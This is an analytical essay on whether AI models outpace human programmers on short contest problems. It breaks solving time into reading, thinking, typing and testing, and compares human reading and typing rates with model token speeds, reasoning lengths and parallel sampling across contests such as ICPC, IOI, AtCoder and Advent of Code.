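# Whether AI outpaces humans on short programming problems, and what human coding speed is worth

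## The claim, and what counts as a short programming problem

In competitive programming, people solve small, precisely stated programming problems under a time limit. A contestant reads the problem, works out a method, writes a program and submits it to an automatic judge, which runs it on hidden tests and reports whether it passed. Contestants include school pupils, university students and professionals, and many employers use the same format to test job applicants. Language models, which are AI systems that produce text and code, now attempt these problems too, and they write far faster than any person can type.

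In July 2025 the Polish competitive programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, beat an OpenAI model at the World Tour Finals, which the Japanese contest company AtCoder holds in Tokyo every year. He told the Guardian afterwards that typing speed leaves humans "bottlenecked", and that the model, though perhaps not the smartest competitor, was "definitely the fastest". His win was narrow, and OpenAI's system beat every human at the next year's finals, according to *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), an article in the newsletter Understanding AI.

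Some people argue more generally that a model must beat a person on any task under a few hundred lines of code once the model understands what the task requires. The argument has four steps.

1. People read and type at bounded rates, so every program costs a person some minimum number of minutes, however obvious the method.
2. Models do not share those bounds.
3. So a model that understands the problem finishes first.
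4. So human speed on such problems loses its value.

Few would dispute step 1, but the size of the minimum is an open question. Step 2 is true of typing, but a model can also produce text only so fast, and it may have a lot to produce. Step 3 follows only if reading and writing take up most of the time. Step 4 depends on why people valued speed, since an employer who sets a timed test may care about some other quality that speed is only a sign of.

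The claim also depends on what "understands" means. If understanding a problem means already knowing a method that solves it, the contestant only has to write the code, and the claim is close to true by definition. The claim is worth testing only if understanding means knowing which output would be right for a given input, because the contestant then still has to find the method, and the claim could prove false.

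### One problem, two kinds of time

A short programming problem is a self-contained task with a written statement, automatic checking and a solution of at most a few hundred lines. The statement is the text that sets the problem, including the input format, the limits on the input's size and usually an example or two. Here is an invented one:

> At each of N stops, a bus driver notes how many more people got on than got off (a negative number if more got off). Find the longest stretch of consecutive stops after which the bus holds as many people as before the stretch. Print its length, or 0 if there is no such stretch. N is at most 200,000, and each number lies between −100 and 100. Time limit: 2 seconds. Example input: 6, then 3 −1 −2 4 −4 5. Output: 5.

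In the example the first five numbers add up to zero, so the answer is 5. The obvious program tries every possible stretch. With 200,000 stops there are about 20 billion of them, which at a billion steps per second means some 20 seconds of computing, ten times the limit. The better method keeps a running total of passengers and records the first stop at which each total appeared. Whenever a total comes up again, the stops in between must cancel out. In Python:

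```python
n = int(input())
changes = list(map(int, input().split()))
first_seen = {0: 0}
total = best = 0
for i, change in enumerate(changes, start=1):
    total += change
    if total in first_seen:
        best = max(best, i - first_seen[total])
    else:
        first_seen[total] = i
print(best)
```

This goes through the list once and finishes in a fraction of a second.

That fraction of a second is the program's running time, or how long the finished program takes to execute. Solving time is the time from first sight of the statement to an accepted program, one that passes every hidden test. The slow program is quicker to think of, so a contestant in a hurry may submit it, get a rejection for exceeding the time limit, and end up with a longer solving time than someone who stopped to think. People who call an AI "faster" at programming sometimes mean that it writes programs sooner and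 sometimes that its programs run quicker. Dębiak's point about typing concerns only solving time.

The length of the answer is a poor guide to whether a task counts as a short programming problem. Fixing a fault in a company's billing software might take two changed lines, but finding those lines could require knowledge of a hundred thousand others, which no problem statement contains. The statement of the bus problem, by contrast, contains everything a solver needs.

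### The strong version and the weak one

The strong version of the claim covers every task under a few hundred lines, while the weak version covers only tasks where reading and typing take up much of the solving time. Splitting a person's solving time T into reading, finding the method, writing (W) and checking shows how far apart these versions are. If writing took no time, the person would finish T / (T − W) times as fast.

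Suppose two people write the same eleven-line program for the bus problem. The times here are made up but reasonable. The first person has seen the running-total trick before and spends one minute reading, one recalling the trick, three typing and one checking, for a total of six. Without the typing, it would take three minutes, making this person twice as fast. The second person has never seen the trick and needs 25 minutes to find it, which brings the total to 30. Without the typing, it would take 27 minutes, a gain in speed of about 11%.

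The obvious objection to the strong version of the claim is that on hard problems, thinking takes up most of the time. In the algorithm division of the 2026 World Tour Finals, where programs either pass the tests or fail, 12 of the world's best competitors had seven hours to solve five problems. Understanding AI reported that two of the problems went unsolved. Seven hours is enough to type a few hundred lines many times over, so typing can't be what stopped them.

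However, OpenAI's system solved all five, so the strong version may turn out to be true while the argument for it is mostly wrong. A model that beats people on problems like these does so by finding methods they didn't, and its typing speed explains very little of the result. Such a win is therefore the wrong evidence for Dębiak's bottleneck. A better test would be an easy problem that both sides are sure to solve, with only their speed compared.

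Dębiak's match fits the definitions awkwardly. It was an optimisation contest (AtCoder calls this kind "heuristic") with a single open-ended problem, scored on solution quality. There is a problem statement and an automatic score, but no program is ever accepted, so solving time has no natural end. Working faster gives a contestant more rounds of improvement before the deadline, whereas in an algorithm contest it means finishing earlier, and how much that helps depends on the scoring rules.

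### How contests count time

The big algorithm contests treat time very differently. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), an individual contest for school pupils, is at one extreme. Contestants get five hours to work on three tasks on each of two days. Each task is worth up to 100 points, divided among subtasks, and a contestant keeps their best score on each subtask from any submission. Someone whose first program earns 30 and 10 points on two subtasks, and whose second earns 0 and 40, ends up with 70. Under the 2026 rules, contestants lose no points for solving a task late in the session or for wrong submissions. A contestant who has full marks after two hours does no better than one who reaches full marks in the last minute, so speed matters only because it leaves time for more subtasks.

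IOI allows 50 submissions per task and, until the last 15 minutes, only one per minute on each task. The one-minute rule wouldn't be much of a burden for any person, but a machine making all 50 submissions on a task before the last 15 minutes would need at least 49 minutes, however quickly it wrote the programs.

Time counts for much more in ICPC, the International Collegiate Programming Contest. University teams of three share one computer and have five hours for ten or more problems. ICPC ranks teams by the number of problems solved and breaks ties by the lowest total time. Each solved problem adds the minutes from the start of the contest to its first accepted submission, plus 20 minutes for every earlier rejected submission on that problem. Programs that fail to compile and problems the team never solves add nothing. A minute spent early in the contest therefore counts toward every problem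 solved after it. ICPC's *Judging Notes NAC2024* give the example of a team that solves one problem after an hour and another after two, for a total of 60 + 120 = 180 minutes.

A fuller sum, for an invented team:

| Problem | Accepted at | Rejected before that | Minutes counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 min | none | 25 |
| B | 70 min | two wrong answers, one compilation error | 70 + 40 = 110 |
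| C | 190 min | one time limit exceeded | 190 + 20 = 210 |
| D | never | four wrong answers | 0 |
| Total | | | 345 |

A rival team that solves the same three problems at 40, 95 and 200 minutes with no rejections has a total of 335. It ranks higher despite being slower on every problem, because the other team lost more time to penalties for rejected submissions than it saved by solving faster.

Now suppose the first team solves A, B and C one after another and could cut ten minutes of typing from each. It would finish A 10 minutes earlier, B 20 and C 30, which takes 60 minutes off its total and puts it comfortably ahead. In general, saving s minutes on each of n problems solved in sequence saves s × n(n + 1)/2 minutes of total time. Because these savings add up and three people share one keyboard, ICPC is probably the format in which typing speed matters most. Even there, total time only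 breaks ties between teams that have solved the same number of problems, so a team with four solved beats every team with three.

AtCoder's scoring is in between. It ranks contestants by points and then by time. Under its *Rules*, a contestant's time is that of the last correct submission, plus five minutes for each wrong attempt on a problem the contestant went on to solve. In one worked example, a contestant solves A at 2:05 and B at 10:56, fails three times on C and gives up on it, then solves D at 88:22, for a final time of 88:22. ICPC's method would add the three solving times, giving 101:23. The order in which an AtCoder contestant solves the problems therefore does not affect the time, while an ICPC team does best to start with the quick ones.

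Points can also outweigh speed. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* page lists five problems worth 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points. A finalist who solved only the two 900-point problems, both in the first half hour, would lose to one who solved only a 2,500-point problem in the final minute.

Running time doesn't count toward any of these totals. A program only has to finish within a limit, which is fairly loose at IOI, where it might be double what the expected solution needs. Splitting the work between several processor threads doesn't get around the limit. IOI adds the threads' times together, so two threads running for five seconds each count as ten seconds. AtCoder uses the larger of elapsed time and processor time.

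### Tokens, reasoning models and harnesses

A model reads and writes in tokens, units of text that average about three or four characters of code. The bus program is just under 300 characters long, or roughly 70 to 100 tokens. Step 2 of the argument would be correct if the model only had to write out the answer.

But the models that do well at contests are reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. These reasoning tokens usually account for the largest part of a model's solving time. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, trained versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron models on contest problems, and single attempts during that training ran to as many as 255,000 tokens. A 300-line program with 30 characters to a line is at most 3,000 tokens, roughly a hundredth of that. So on a hard problem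 the model, much like the person who has never seen the trick, spends most of its time finding the method, and typing rates do not predict which of them will be faster.

A model also rarely enters a contest without a harness, which is software that runs the model's code, manages its attempts and submits its answers. A harness can be simple. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) reported that Ahmed El-Kishky, an OpenAI researcher, had confirmed that the company's models at the 2025 ICPC finals could compile and test their programs but had no internet access.

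The harness that Ficek and colleagues built has the model write up to 200 candidate programs at once, a technique called parallel sampling. It compiles them, groups similar ones and submits one program from each of ten groups. The model then receives the subtask scores and writes a new batch. The process runs for up to five rounds, enough to use all 50 submissions that IOI allows. On the 2025 IOI problems, the smaller of their two models averaged 291 points out of 600 with a single attempt at each problem. With the harness it averaged 468, above that year's gold-medal threshold of 438.3.

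In that procedure, extra candidates written side by side add little to the solving time if there are enough machines, but each extra round has to wait for the one before it. IOI and AtCoder give a program no credit for running in parallel, but their scoring doesn't account for a contestant that writes several programs at once, presumably because no human could. The solving time measured for such a system therefore depends on the model, the harness and the number of machines together.

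## How to time a human programmer

Most contest records show when a program was accepted but not when the contestant started on the problem. A problem that an ICPC team solved at minute 190 may have taken the team twenty minutes or three hours. The most reliable human times come from events that release one problem to everyone at the same time.

Even a clean time is a single number, so an observer has to divide it up to see how much went on reading and typing. Psychologists have measured the speed of both in very large samples. The other two parts of the time, finding the method and debugging, have no natural rate.

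### Reading and typing

The best figure for reading speed comes from *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019), which pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants. Adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, and most read between 175 and 300. The participants were mostly university students reading in their first language, and second-language readers are slower.

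A reading speed of 238 words a minute is probably too fast for a problem statement. Brysbaert counted only reading for comprehension or pleasure, and left out studies in which people read to retrieve facts afterwards. Careful contestants read more like the people in the excluded studies, because overlooking a phrase like "at most" can lose them half an hour. The reading researcher Ronald Carver put reading to learn at 200 words a minute and reading to memorise at 138.

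*Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, 2018) measured the typing speed of 168,960 volunteers, who each copied 15 English sentences. They averaged 52 words a minute, counting every five characters as a word. The fastest tenth averaged 90, and a few people reached 120 or more. The volunteers came from a commercial typing site, were mostly young, and had mostly taken a typing course, so they may well type faster than people in general.

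Copying sentences is also easier than writing code. The volunteers read and memorised each sentence first, and the clock ran only from the first keypress to the last. The sentences had simple punctuation and few digits, whereas a program is full of brackets, operators and invented names. But code editors fill in indentation and closing brackets automatically, which saves some keystrokes. It's unclear which effect is larger.

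### Understanding code

Field studies of professional programmers measure the share of time spent on each activity, because nobody reads code at a steady number of words a minute. For *Measuring Program Comprehension* (2018), Xia, Bao and colleagues used software to log 3,148 working hours on the computers of 78 developers at two Chinese outsourcing companies. Comprehension took 58% of the time, navigation (moving around the code and the web) 24%, editing 5%, and everything else 13%.

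A developer whose editing took no time at all would therefore get through the same work only about 5% faster.

The 58% figure may not carry over to contests, because the projects ran from 300,000 to more than five million lines of code, while a contestant starts from an empty file. The software also inferred comprehension from signals such as a drifting mouse, and it counted inspecting a paused program as comprehension, so the 58% includes some debugging. An older laboratory experiment that Xia and colleagues cite, with ten people and two debugging tasks, put comprehension at only about 35%. The field study does show how small the share of time spent typing can get when there is a lot to understand.

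### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024) argue in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that people would still be slow with dictation or a better keyboard, because the limit lies deeper than the fingers. They start from an expert typist at 120 words a minute, which is ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information (the answer to one yes-or-no question), so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Meister told The Transmitter that in the next second the typist could produce any of roughly 1,000 different strings, and picking one out of 1,000 takes about ten yes-or-no answers.

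Zheng and Meister then calculated the same rate for activities other than typing. Memorising binary digits comes to about 5 bits a second and top-level Tetris to about 7. Their most useful case is blindfolded Rubik's cube solving, because it separates looking from moving. In a record solve of 12.78 seconds, the solver spent about 5.5 seconds inspecting the cube. A cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so the solver took in 65 bits in 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits a second. Inspection took nearly as long as the blindfolded turning, which suggests that the hands were not the main limit. Speech is only slightly faster, at 13 bits a second for a comfortable lecturing pace of 160 words a minute.

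The figure counts only choices that change the result. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, points out that pressing a key slightly harder adds nothing to the rate because it does not change the text. Some neuroscientists object to this way of counting. Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the body's unconscious control of movement would give a vastly higher rate, though he accepted the estimate for conscious tasks. The objection matters little for programming because the judge receives only the text.

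A second objection is that some people seem to take in a whole page at a glance. Zheng and Meister reply that such people would win the memory championships, where the record for memorizing binary digits in five minutes is 1,467, or about 5 bits a second.

Zheng and Meister's figure of 10 bits a second is an order-of-magnitude estimate, too rough for timing programmers. Their own list gives 28 to 45 bits a second for reading and 39 for speech measured across 17 languages. Brysbaert's average reader, at 238 words a minute, takes in about 20 bits a second, assuming five characters to a word and one bit to a character. At 10 bits a second, a 500-word problem statement would take over four minutes to read, but ordinary readers finish it in about two. Using the figure to time typing would be circular, because it was derived from a typing speed of 120 words a minute.

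The rate of 10 bits a second also doesn't predict how long it takes to find the method. If an expert knows 1,000 standard techniques, picking the right one requires about ten bits of information, which should take about one second at that rate. Experts often take minutes or hours, presumably because they spend most of that time on ideas that fail and don't appear in the finished program.

So the direct measurements are the better basis for a time budget. The 10-bit estimate adds some reason to think that a better keyboard would not raise the human speed limit much.

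### A floor for one problem

At 240 words a minute, a programmer reads a 500-word problem statement in 500 / 240 = 2.1 minutes. A 120-line program with 30 characters to the line has 3,600 characters, or 720 words at the typist's standard of five characters each. Typing it at 100 words a minute takes 7.2 minutes, for a total of 9.3 minutes. A 300-line program has 9,000 characters, or 1,800 words, and takes 18 minutes to type, which raises the total to about 20 minutes.

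A hundred words a minute is generous, being faster than the average of the fastest tenth in Dhakal and colleagues' sample. Other typing speeds give these totals, with 2.1 minutes of reading included each time:

| Typing speed | 120 lines | 300 lines |
|---|---|---|
| 52 words a minute (average volunteer) | 15.9 min | 36.7 min |
| 90 (fastest tenth) | 10.1 min | 22.1 min |
| 100 | 9.3 min | 20.1 min |
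| 120 (a few people) | 8.1 min | 17.1 min |

All of these leave out the time spent thinking, testing and correcting the program. They are minimum times for a person who knows the entire solution as soon as they finish reading the problem statement, then types it without pausing or making a logic error.

Few people type programs that way, so the typing part of an observed time is hard to interpret. The bus program comes to about 60 typist's words, which take 36 seconds at 100 words a minute, but the invented timings in the previous section allowed three minutes. That is 20 words a minute, about the pace of the slowest tenth of Dhakal and colleagues' volunteers. It's realistic for somebody who works out the details while typing, but then most of the three minutes is thinking. Removing only the 36 seconds of finger movement from that six-minute solve would make the person about 11% faster. The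 earlier calculation doubled the speed only because it also removed the time spent composing.

### What the fastest people did

Advent of Code is a series of programming puzzles that the programmer Eric Wastl publishes every December. Each day's puzzle has two parts, and the second appears only after the solver answers the first correctly. Everyone gets the puzzle at the same moment, and until 2025 the site listed the first hundred people to finish. The lists from December 2021 predate ChatGPT by almost a year.

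Participants run their programs on their own machines and submit only the answer, so a program has to work on only one input, whereas a contest judge would run it on hidden tests. This lets them be a little less careful, and their times are probably a bit shorter than if they had to get a program accepted by a judge.

According to Advent of Code's leaderboard, the second-placed finisher on 10 December 2021 completed both parts of the puzzle in 3 minutes 54 seconds, the third in 4:22 and the hundredth in 8:06. On 12 December, the winner took 5:03 and the hundredth finisher 12:40.

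Most of these people beat the 9.3-minute floor, and the fastest took less than half that time. This is possible because the floor assumes careful reading and a 120-line program, while experts read less carefully and write shorter programs.

Advent of Code statements wrap each task in a story. Experienced solvers jump to the example and the final question, which saves time but risks missing a rule. Carver put skimming at 450 words a minute and scanning for particular words at 650, so 500 words would take 67 or 46 seconds. Brysbaert doubts that skimming is a distinct mode of reading, and found support only for a difference between reading and scanning.

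Experts also type much less. Many keep prepared code for recurring parts, such as reading the input, searching a grid or finding a shortest path, and paste it in. If half of the 120 lines already exist, typing the rest at 100 words a minute takes 3.6 minutes instead of 7.2. ICPC teams bring printed notes but no files, so they have to retype their prepared code, which saves thinking but very few keystrokes. Language choice matters at least as much. Python has built-in lists, dictionaries and sorting, and a solver who only needs one right answer can leave out everything that makes a program presentable. Thirty short lines, or about 900 characters, are often enough for both parts of a puzzle and take a minute and a half to type at 120 words a minute.

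Skimming 500 words at 450 a minute and typing 900 characters at 120 words a minute takes 2.6 minutes in total. That would have left the person who finished in 3:54 about 80 seconds to find both methods, run the program and submit two answers. I assumed these lengths because the list has no keystroke data, but the estimate suggests that on an easy puzzle the best people are close to the limit of how fast they can read and type.

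A few places further down, mistakes seem to matter more than typing speed. In Advent of Code's list for 12 December, Keenan G finished the first part at 2:54 and ecnerwala at 2:55. Ecnerwala then finished the second part at 5:03 and won the day, while Keenan G finished at 8:50, in 25th place. The second part of a puzzle usually changes a rule and needs only a few new lines, so typing can explain hardly any of the nearly four-minute gap. Two days earlier, a contestant listed as larry was second to finish the first part, at 2:02, but came 47th for the day. A wrong idea or a bug seems the likeliest explanation in both cases. These gaps are about as close as public records come to measuring debugging. Among people who had been equally quick until then, one mistake could take more time than all the typing in the puzzle.

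### What happens as problems get harder

The lists above include only the first hundred people to finish. Contestants who never solve a problem have no solving time, so an average leaves out the people who found the problem hardest and makes it look quicker to solve than it is. This error becomes serious on harder problems.

One way around this is to compare the floor with the time that organisers allow, which works out at 100 minutes a task at IOI and 84 minutes a problem in the algorithm division of the 2026 World Tour Finals. For longer work, the forecaster Dan Schwarz estimated in *Superhuman Coders in AI 2027 - Not So Fast* (2025) that tasks from a benchmark of AI research engineering take about 500 lines of code and about eight hours for a skilled human. Some of those eight hours are presumably spent waiting for programs to run.

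The table uses the expert's rates throughout, with 500 words skimmed at 450 words a minute and typing at 120 words a minute. It assumes 30 lines for an Advent of Code puzzle and 120 for a contest problem. The last column shows how many times as fast the person would be if reading and typing took no time.

| Problem | Total time | Reading and typing | Share | Speed if both were free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
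| Advent of Code, 10 December 2021, second place | 3.9 min | 2.6 min | 67% | 3.0 times |
| Advent of Code, 12 December 2021, first place | 5.1 min | 2.6 min | 52% | 2.1 times |
| World Tour Finals 2026, time allowed per problem | 84 min | 7.1 min | 8% | 1.09 times |
| IOI, time allowed per task | 100 min | 7.1 min | 7% | 1.08 times |
| 500-line research task, Schwarz's estimate | 480 min | 26 min | 5% | 1.06 times |

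The contest rows are rough estimates. Strong contestants finish some tasks well before time runs out, which raises the share, while a problem nobody solves would lower it. Doubling the length of the contest programs would bring the share to about 16% at most. But no reasonable choice of lengths closes the gap between the first two rows and the rest, because typing time grows with the length of the program, while the time needed to find a solution can grow almost without limit even if the program stays at a hundred lines.

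The typing argument therefore holds for easy problems, where a strong solver sees the method while still reading. Those solvers are within a factor of two or three of their physical limit. Talent and practice won't get them through a two-part puzzle in one minute, so anything that can finish one that fast will beat them all. The argument also partly applies to long but routine programs, where 300 lines take even a fast typist a quarter of an hour.

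The argument fails on hard problems. A finalist in Tokyo who could read and type instantly would save perhaps seven of the 84 minutes spent on each problem.

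## How to time a model

A model's solving time has much the same stages as a person's. The model reads the statement, looks for a method, writes the program, runs it on tests and, if the judge rejects it, tries again. Apart from reading and running programs, all of this consists of writing tokens one after another, so a rough estimate needs only a few numbers:

solving time ≈ initial wait + tokens written ÷ tokens per second + time spent running programs

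Measurements support the middle term. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) had models choose components for simulations and found that response time was almost proportional to the number of tokens. Turning on reasoning made some models take more than ten times as long. *When LLMs Develop Languages* (2026) reports the same pattern for Qwen3-8B, a small downloadable model, running on a single graphics card.

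### Reading the statement

A model takes almost no time to read a problem statement because it processes the whole text in parallel. The research group Epoch AI timed how long several 2026 models took to begin an answer with reasoning switched off. It sent prompts of 50,000 to 900,000 tokens that asked for the single word "OK", and fitted a curve to the delays. The fixed part of the delay was 0.5 to 1.8 seconds. At a prompt length of 100,000 tokens, another 10,000 tokens added 0.07 to 0.22 seconds.

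A 500-word statement is around 700 tokens, so on these figures a model reads it in about a hundredth of a second. The statement is much shorter than any prompt Epoch AI tested, so this is an extrapolation, but even ten times the estimate would be only a tenth of a second. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the whole delay would be about 1.5 seconds, nearly all of it from network traffic, queueing and producing the first token. A careful human reader needs 2.1 minutes to read the same statement.

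### Output speeds in late 2026

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis repeatedly times the services that AI companies sell. Its *GPT-6 Astra* lists 45 to 49 tokens a second, depending on the reasoning effort the user requests, and its *Claude Fable 5.1* lists 55 to 69. Both models came out in September 2026, and their makers released successors in November. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives 52.8 tokens a second for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. So the strongest models run at roughly half the 100 tokens a second that people often use for quick estimates.

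These figures vary a lot. At maximum effort, Artificial Analysis has at different times listed GPT-6 Astra at 71, 54, 45 and 39 tokens a second. Some of the variation may come from how speed is defined. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* divides the tokens by the total request time, so a long initial wait lowers the speed, and a figure that excludes the wait will be higher. Demand also affects speed. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* promises paying customers a steadier speed than the standard service "even during peak demand", which implies that the standard service slows when busy. Anyone timing a model should therefore run the test at several times of day.

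Customers can also buy speed. According to SemiAnalysis, a newsletter about the chip industry, the same hardware can serve many users slowly or a single user quickly, and users will pay more for the faster service. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* offers a fast mode at up to 2.5 times the normal speed for twice the price per token. In October 2026, OpenAI began selling an Ultrafast mode for GPT-6 Astra. According to *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026), this mode generates tokens up to eight times as fast as standard. Eight times 45 tokens a second would be 360.

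The fastest services run on specialised hardware. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) advertises up to 750 tokens a second for GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, on Cerebras chips, though OpenAI offered this speed only to selected customers at first. VentureBeat (2026) reported that Artificial Analysis had independently timed a different model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, also on Cerebras hardware, at 981 tokens a second, 23 times the median provider's speed.

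### The break-even

The example from the human side has a 500-word statement and a 120-line solution. The solution is about 1,200 tokens, which a model writes in 12 seconds at 100 tokens a second. Writing 30,000 reasoning tokens first adds five minutes, and writing 300,000 in sequence adds 50 minutes.

The human floor for this problem was 9.3 minutes, or 558 seconds. At 100 tokens a second, a model writes about 56,000 tokens in that time. If it needs fewer, it finishes before any human typing at 100 words a minute could. If it needs more, a person might in principle finish first. Here is the same sum at the measured and advertised speeds:

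| Service | Tokens a second | 1,200 tokens of code | 30,000 reasoning tokens | 300,000 reasoning tokens | Break-even with 9.3 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-number estimate | 100 | 12 s | 5.0 min | 50 min | 56,000 tokens |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 45 | 27 s | 11.1 min | 111 min | 25,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, second-highest effort | 62 | 19 s | 8.1 min | 81 min | 35,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast, advertised maximum | 360 | 3 s | 1.4 min | 14 min | 201,000 |
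| GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras, advertised maximum | 750 | 2 s | 0.7 min | 7 min | 419,000 |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras | 981 | 1 s | 0.5 min | 5 min | 547,000 |

The break-even includes the code itself, so GPT-6 Astra has about 24,000 tokens left for reasoning and testing. The break-even would range from 22,000 to 40,000 tokens between the lowest and highest speeds that Artificial Analysis has listed for the model.

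I think the code column is the most important. GPT-6 Astra writes the program about 16 times as fast as a person typing at 100 words a minute, as you would expect from the original argument. But with 30,000 tokens of reasoning, writing the program takes only about 4% of the model's solving time, so the model would hardly finish any sooner if it wrote the code instantly. The same is true of a human contestant on a hard problem.

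The number of tokens a model can write in the time a person takes depends on the problem. The second-placed finisher in Advent of Code on 10 December 2021 took 3:54, and GPT-6 Astra would write about 10,500 tokens in that time at its standard speed. An IOI contestant has an average of 100 minutes per task, enough for 270,000 tokens. So a model can do a great deal of reasoning and still keep pace on problems that are hard for people, but surprisingly little on easy ones, where its advantage in typing ought to be clearest.

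### How many reasoning tokens a problem takes

Unlike the length of the program, the amount of reasoning is hard to predict from the problem statement. *LLM Complexity* (2026) tested five open-weight models on twelve algorithmic tasks with lists of 10 to 100 items. Across tasks, token use had little relation to how much computation the standard algorithm needs in the worst case. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) found a clearer pattern within single tasks. On three tasks, including deciding whether two points in a network are connected, GPT-5.2 used reasoning tokens in proportion to the size of the input.

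I wouldn't apply either result directly to contests, because a model that writes a program doesn't have to work through the input itself. In the bus problem, the program is the same for ten stops and for 200,000. The token count should depend on how hard the method is to find, which people can't tell from the problem statement either.

Users have some control over the wait through the effort setting. On Artificial Analysis's test prompts, GPT-6 Astra began its answer after 3 seconds at low effort, 6 at medium, 37 at high and 200 at maximum. Its score on the company's index of difficult tasks rose from 43 at low effort to 52 at medium and 57 at maximum. Going from medium to maximum gained five points but multiplied the wait by 34. On an easy problem, maximum effort is probably a mistake for anyone who cares about speed.

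Models also differ in how much they write to reach the same result. In a September 2026 comparison, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 the same score on that index at maximum effort, but Astra used 27,000 output tokens per task and Fable used 78,000. Fable writes faster, but at the speeds above it would still need nearly twice as long per task. These tasks are mostly longer than a contest problem, so only the comparison between the models carries over. A new model can also be quicker without a higher token speed if it writes less. OpenAI claims in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its November models get better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens.

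### Testing and retrying

Running a short program takes seconds at most. The model takes longer to write the test, read the output and decide what to change. Suppose one round of testing involves 600 tokens of test code, 2,000 tokens of reasoning about the result, a two-second run and a 1.5-second wait for the model to start up again. At 45 tokens a second, the round takes about a minute, nearly all of it spent generating tokens.

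That minute is often worthwhile, because a model takes much longer to work through an example in text than to execute it. In *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026), models took seconds to minutes on formal-language tasks (questions about strings of symbols that follow strict rules), and the equivalent programs were tens of thousands to over 350,000 times faster. However, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns developers that GPT-6 Astra tends to run broader tests than smaller coding tasks need.

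GPT-6 Astra takes about 5.2 minutes to solve a problem when it uses 10,000 reasoning tokens and one round of testing: 1.5 seconds of waiting, 3.7 minutes of reasoning, 27 seconds of writing code and a minute of testing. With 30,000 reasoning tokens it takes 12.6 minutes, longer than the human floor, though few people would get near that floor.

A model may have to repeat most of this after a rejected submission. If each attempt takes t minutes and succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the average time to a solution is t / p. A model that takes five minutes per attempt and succeeds half the time therefore needs ten minutes on average, not counting any penalty time.

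### Many attempts at once

Parallel sampling reduces the time spent on retries by running attempts simultaneously. Suppose an attempt takes 31,200 tokens (30,000 of reasoning and 1,200 of code) and succeeds one time in five. At 45 tokens a second, it lasts 11.6 minutes. Ten attempts could take 116 minutes in sequence but take only 11.6 in parallel. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%.

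OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a price of $50 per million output tokens, which makes each attempt cost $1.56 and all ten $15.60. Running all ten in parallel costs more on average than making one attempt at a time, because someone working sequentially can stop at the first success. That would take about 4.5 attempts on average, costing $7 and taking 52 minutes. Parallel sampling therefore saves 40 minutes for about $9 more.

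There are several situations where it doesn't help:

- The attempts share an error. If the statement is ambiguous and the model misreads it the same way every time, ten candidates are ten copies of one wrong program.
- Nobody can tell which candidate is right. The example in the statement may not be enough to separate the correct program from nine plausible ones, and wrong submissions can cost penalty time.
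- The solution needs one long line of reasoning. Copies of the model can try different ideas, but they can't each do a tenth of an argument in which every step depends on the one before it. At 45 tokens a second, 300,000 tokens in sequence take 111 minutes however many machines there are.
- Each attempt has almost no chance. With a success rate of 1%, ten attempts succeed 10% of the time. It takes 200 to reach 87%, and those cost $312.

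GPT-6 Astra's limit of 128,000 output tokens per response complicates the third case, because a reasoning chain of 300,000 tokens would need at least three responses. Real harnesses do this by mixing parallel and sequential work, as Ficek and colleagues' harness does with its rounds of feedback. This is one reason OpenAI's system could still need hours on the hardest problems at the 2026 World Tour Finals.

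### What models can solve without reasoning

The opposite extreme is to allow no written reasoning, so that the first thing the model writes is the answer. *Think Fast*, from June 2026, tests models this way and expresses the result as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human time, that a model completes about half the time. A model with a four-minute horizon, for example, would solve about half of the problems that take people four minutes.

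The horizon depends heavily on whose times are used. For problems from Codeforces, a website that runs frequent algorithm contests, *Think Fast* used the median of the top 200 submission times. These participants are fast, so a four-minute horizon might correspond to about 15 minutes for an ordinary participant. Codeforces also normally counts submission times from the start of the contest, so the time for a later problem can include work on earlier ones. Using the fastest submissions probably reduces this effect, since some people go straight to a later problem, but I doubt it removes it.

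A short horizon would also be weak evidence about the ability to find methods, because a problem that top contestants finish in three or four minutes must have a short solution that they saw almost immediately.

When answering without reasoning works, the wait and the code for the 120-line example take 28 seconds at 45 tokens a second, about a twentieth of the human floor. This is the case in the original argument, where the model understands the problem and only has to write the program. OpenAI's guide says reasoning can't be turned off in GPT-6 Astra but can be in the smaller GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna.

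A wrong answer that takes 28 seconds has no solving time, but making a quick attempt first can still save time. Suppose the quick attempt succeeds half the time and the fallback is an attempt with 30,000 reasoning tokens, which takes 11.6 minutes. The average is then 28 seconds plus half of 11.6 minutes, or 6.3 minutes, compared with 11.6 for reasoning every time. This assumes that the fallback always works and that the tests reliably catch wrong quick answers. If the tests miss one, the harness submits it and incurs the penalty.

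### Twelve puzzles in under two hours

Advent of Code 2025 had twelve days of puzzles. In one test, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, solved all of them in less than two hours working through the days in sequence, or in 15 to 40 minutes working on them in parallel.

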